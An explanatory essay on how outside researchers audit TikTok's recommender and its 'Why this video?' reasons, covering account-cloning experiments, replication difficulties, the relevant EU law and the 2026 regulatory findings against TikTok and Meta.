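Outsiders usually can't make a heatmap for a commercial recommender because they have no access to the model, so they have to rely on what the company tells them. TikTok has a panel called "Why this video?" in each video's share menu. Popular Science's *TikTok to tell users the 'why' behind 'For You'* described it as a hint that reveals no major details of the algorithm, and Social Media Today noticed that the panel introduces its reasons with "may include". *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025) reports that Instagram and LinkedIn also give reasons for some recommended posts.

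*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used automated accounts to check the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. The researchers had programmed the accounts, so they knew everything each one had done and could compare it with TikTok's reasons. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never written a comment.

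This explanation is wrong even with the hedge "may include", since a comment that doesn't exist can't have influenced anything. The 34% is also a minimum for that account, because the comparison can expose only reasons that refer to something the account never did. If an account has liked cooking videos, "you liked similar videos" passes the check whether or not the likes affected the ranking.

Other reasons were too general to be useful. Mousavi and colleagues found that TikTok's explanations always included some that were unrelated to the individual user, such as "This video is popular in your country". That may be true, but it doesn't explain why TikTok chose this video over thousands of other popular ones.

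### How quickly audit results go out of date

TikTok may have changed its panel since the audit. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two earlier audits of what influences the feed, but didn't retest the stated reasons. The work took about nine person-months. The published code for one audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the code for the other didn't work. TikTok had also changed, with about one item in four now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream. The structure of its web pages changed several times during the study. TikTok banned five of the automated accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards.

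Even two new accounts that behaved identically saw very different feeds. Mosnar and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of hashtags two videos share by the number of distinct hashtags across both. The average for the two feeds was 10%, whereas the original study reported a similarity of 35% about three years earlier. An auditor who compares an account that likes videos with one that doesn't could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the likes.

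The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose one video has the hashtags "cat" and "funny" and another has "cutecat" and "dog". Their Jaccard index is 0 because they have no identical hashtags, but the researchers' more lenient measure counts them as fully similar because "cutecat" contains "cat". By the Jaccard index, moving an account to another country usually cut its similarity to American accounts to about a tenth of the similarity among American accounts. By the lenient measure, the similarity fell only from 80–90% to about 65%.

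In the most striking disagreement with the earlier audits, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching affected the feed most, whereas the earlier audits had found that following a creator did. TikTok may have changed its recommender, but a simpler possibility is that the 2025 audit compared watching with actions that never reached the recommender. The audit ran on TikTok's website, and the researchers used EU data protection law to request the records TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing when people used the website themselves, whereas actions in the mobile app appeared as expected.

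The original audit was also flawed, because some accounts watched a smaller share of each video they were supposed to like than the other accounts did. So neither result reliably shows how TikTok weighs a follow against a longer viewing time.

### Cloning an account to test one action

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, avoided some of these problems by using the mobile app and copying accounts. They ran the app on simulated Android phones and recorded the data it sent to TikTok about each video watched or skipped. They then sent the same records on behalf of new accounts that had never played the videos. If two copies with the same history then behave differently, any difference in their feeds should come from that behaviour or from chance.

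The researchers first checked that the copying worked. They made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each without sending any new viewing data. All four got far more cooking videos than fresh accounts did, and their shares of cooking videos were statistically indistinguishable from the original account's.

In the first experiment, three pairs of account copies each responded to cooking videos differently over the next 200 videos per account. For the pair that kept watching them, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed (122 of 400 videos). For the pair that skipped them within two seconds, it made up 16%. For the pair that watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested", it made up 4.75% (19 videos), which was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no history of watching cooking videos.

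In the main experiment, the researchers compared skipping with "Not Interested" five times for each of three topics. Afterwards, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their twins continued to reject it. The researchers counted a relapse if the account that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Share of feed after initial interest | Share for an account with no such interest | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
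|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to establish that the topics differ. In total, there were 11 relapses after skipping and 5 after "Not Interested", which is better evidence that the button has a more lasting effect. A relapse isn't necessarily a fault in the recommender, since someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them, but it is more worrying for someone trying to stay away from gambling.

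The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo classified videos as on or off topic. In a check against human judgements, it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. The true shares are therefore probably higher, but the same error affected every group. Kaplan and colleagues warn that real people have many interests and can like, comment, share and follow, which their accounts did not do. People may not find the button, because it is in the share menu or appears after a long press on the video.

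Cloning resembles deleting a film from a viewing history, except that it tests the whole live system, including the selection of candidates and any rules applied after ranking. It measures how pressing the button changes a user's feed. Because the result is a change in a topic's share of hundreds of videos, it can't explain why one particular video appeared. The panel is meant to explain that in a sentence anyone can read, but the user has no way to check the explanation.

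The two approaches could be combined. An auditor could have one clone comment on cooking videos while another only watches them, then compare both the feeds and the stated reasons. If the feeds stayed alike but only the first account saw "You commented on similar videos", the reason would be true of the account but probably misleading as an explanation of its feed. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test comments, so how real comments affect the feed is still unknown.

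### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must list the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling.

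Article 27 requires a platform to describe the main parameters of its recommender as a whole, but not to give a reason for each video. A platform could therefore describe its parameters correctly in its terms and conditions and still display false reasons next to individual videos.

The law requires more when an automated decision seriously affects someone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description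 of every step is enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, although the Court didn't prescribe a test for this. It suggested that a company could explain the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For example, the company might say that the customer would have got the contract if their income had been €200 higher. The company can establish this by running its model again with the higher income, which is more reliable than inferring it from a SHAP value.

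Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, except critical infrastructure. Film recommenders aren't on that list. Classifiers that read X-rays usually count as high-risk under the separate rules for medical devices, so Article 86 generally wouldn't apply to a patient whose scan a classifier had misread.

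The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is not entirely clear whether the right it grants is also postponed. But the right covers only systems classified as high-risk, so people may find it hard to use before December 2027.

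### What regulators have pursued

The main DSA cases about feeds in 2026 concerned users' choices and the risks to their wellbeing, not whether the stated reasons were true. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced on 5 May in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) that it would examine whether manipulative design keeps people from choosing a feed that isn't based on profiling. It cited Article 27.3, on switching between options, and Article 25.1, which bans deceptive interfaces. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) reports that four civil-society groups had complained about Meta in April 2025. Meta told The Irish Times that it disagreed with any suggestion of a breach (*Instagram and Facebook are being investigated over content recommender systems*).

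The European Commission has instead used the DSA's rules on assessing and reducing risks. In February, its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) treated the personalised recommender as an addictive feature, along with infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications. In July, its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) reported similar preliminary findings about Meta.

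The findings of 6 November 2026 focused on TikTok's feed itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* raises the concern that people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. The Commission thinks TikTok neither adequately assessed this "rabbit hole" effect nor did enough to reduce it. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* adds that, in the Commission's view, the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's explicit wish to see less of something. The Commission's proposed changes include relying more on explicit preferences, making the controls easier to find and no longer using viewing time as a signal.

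The cloning experiment only partly fits this view. The "Not Interested" button outweighed viewing time as long as the accounts kept using it, but the topic sometimes returned once they stopped and kept watching. The experiment didn't cover videos about mental health, and the Commission may have evidence that outside researchers lack.

*ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) examined mental health and war content and found no evidence that TikTok led accounts into rabbit holes of extreme content, though recommendations for food and beauty care became increasingly similar. The lack of evidence for rabbit holes doesn't directly contradict the Commission, whose complaint is about repetition. A long run of sad videos can be harmful even if none of them is extreme. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok called some of the Commission's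 statements "fundamentally inaccurate". The Commission's findings are preliminary, and TikTok can respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that many auditors declined to judge matters already under investigation. KPMG gave no verdict on TikTok's transparency obligations. Deloitte's audit of Shein, an online marketplace, left out seven areas, including how the company explains its recommender and lets users change it. Deloitte said it couldn't obtain all the relevant information because the Commission's proceedings were confidential.
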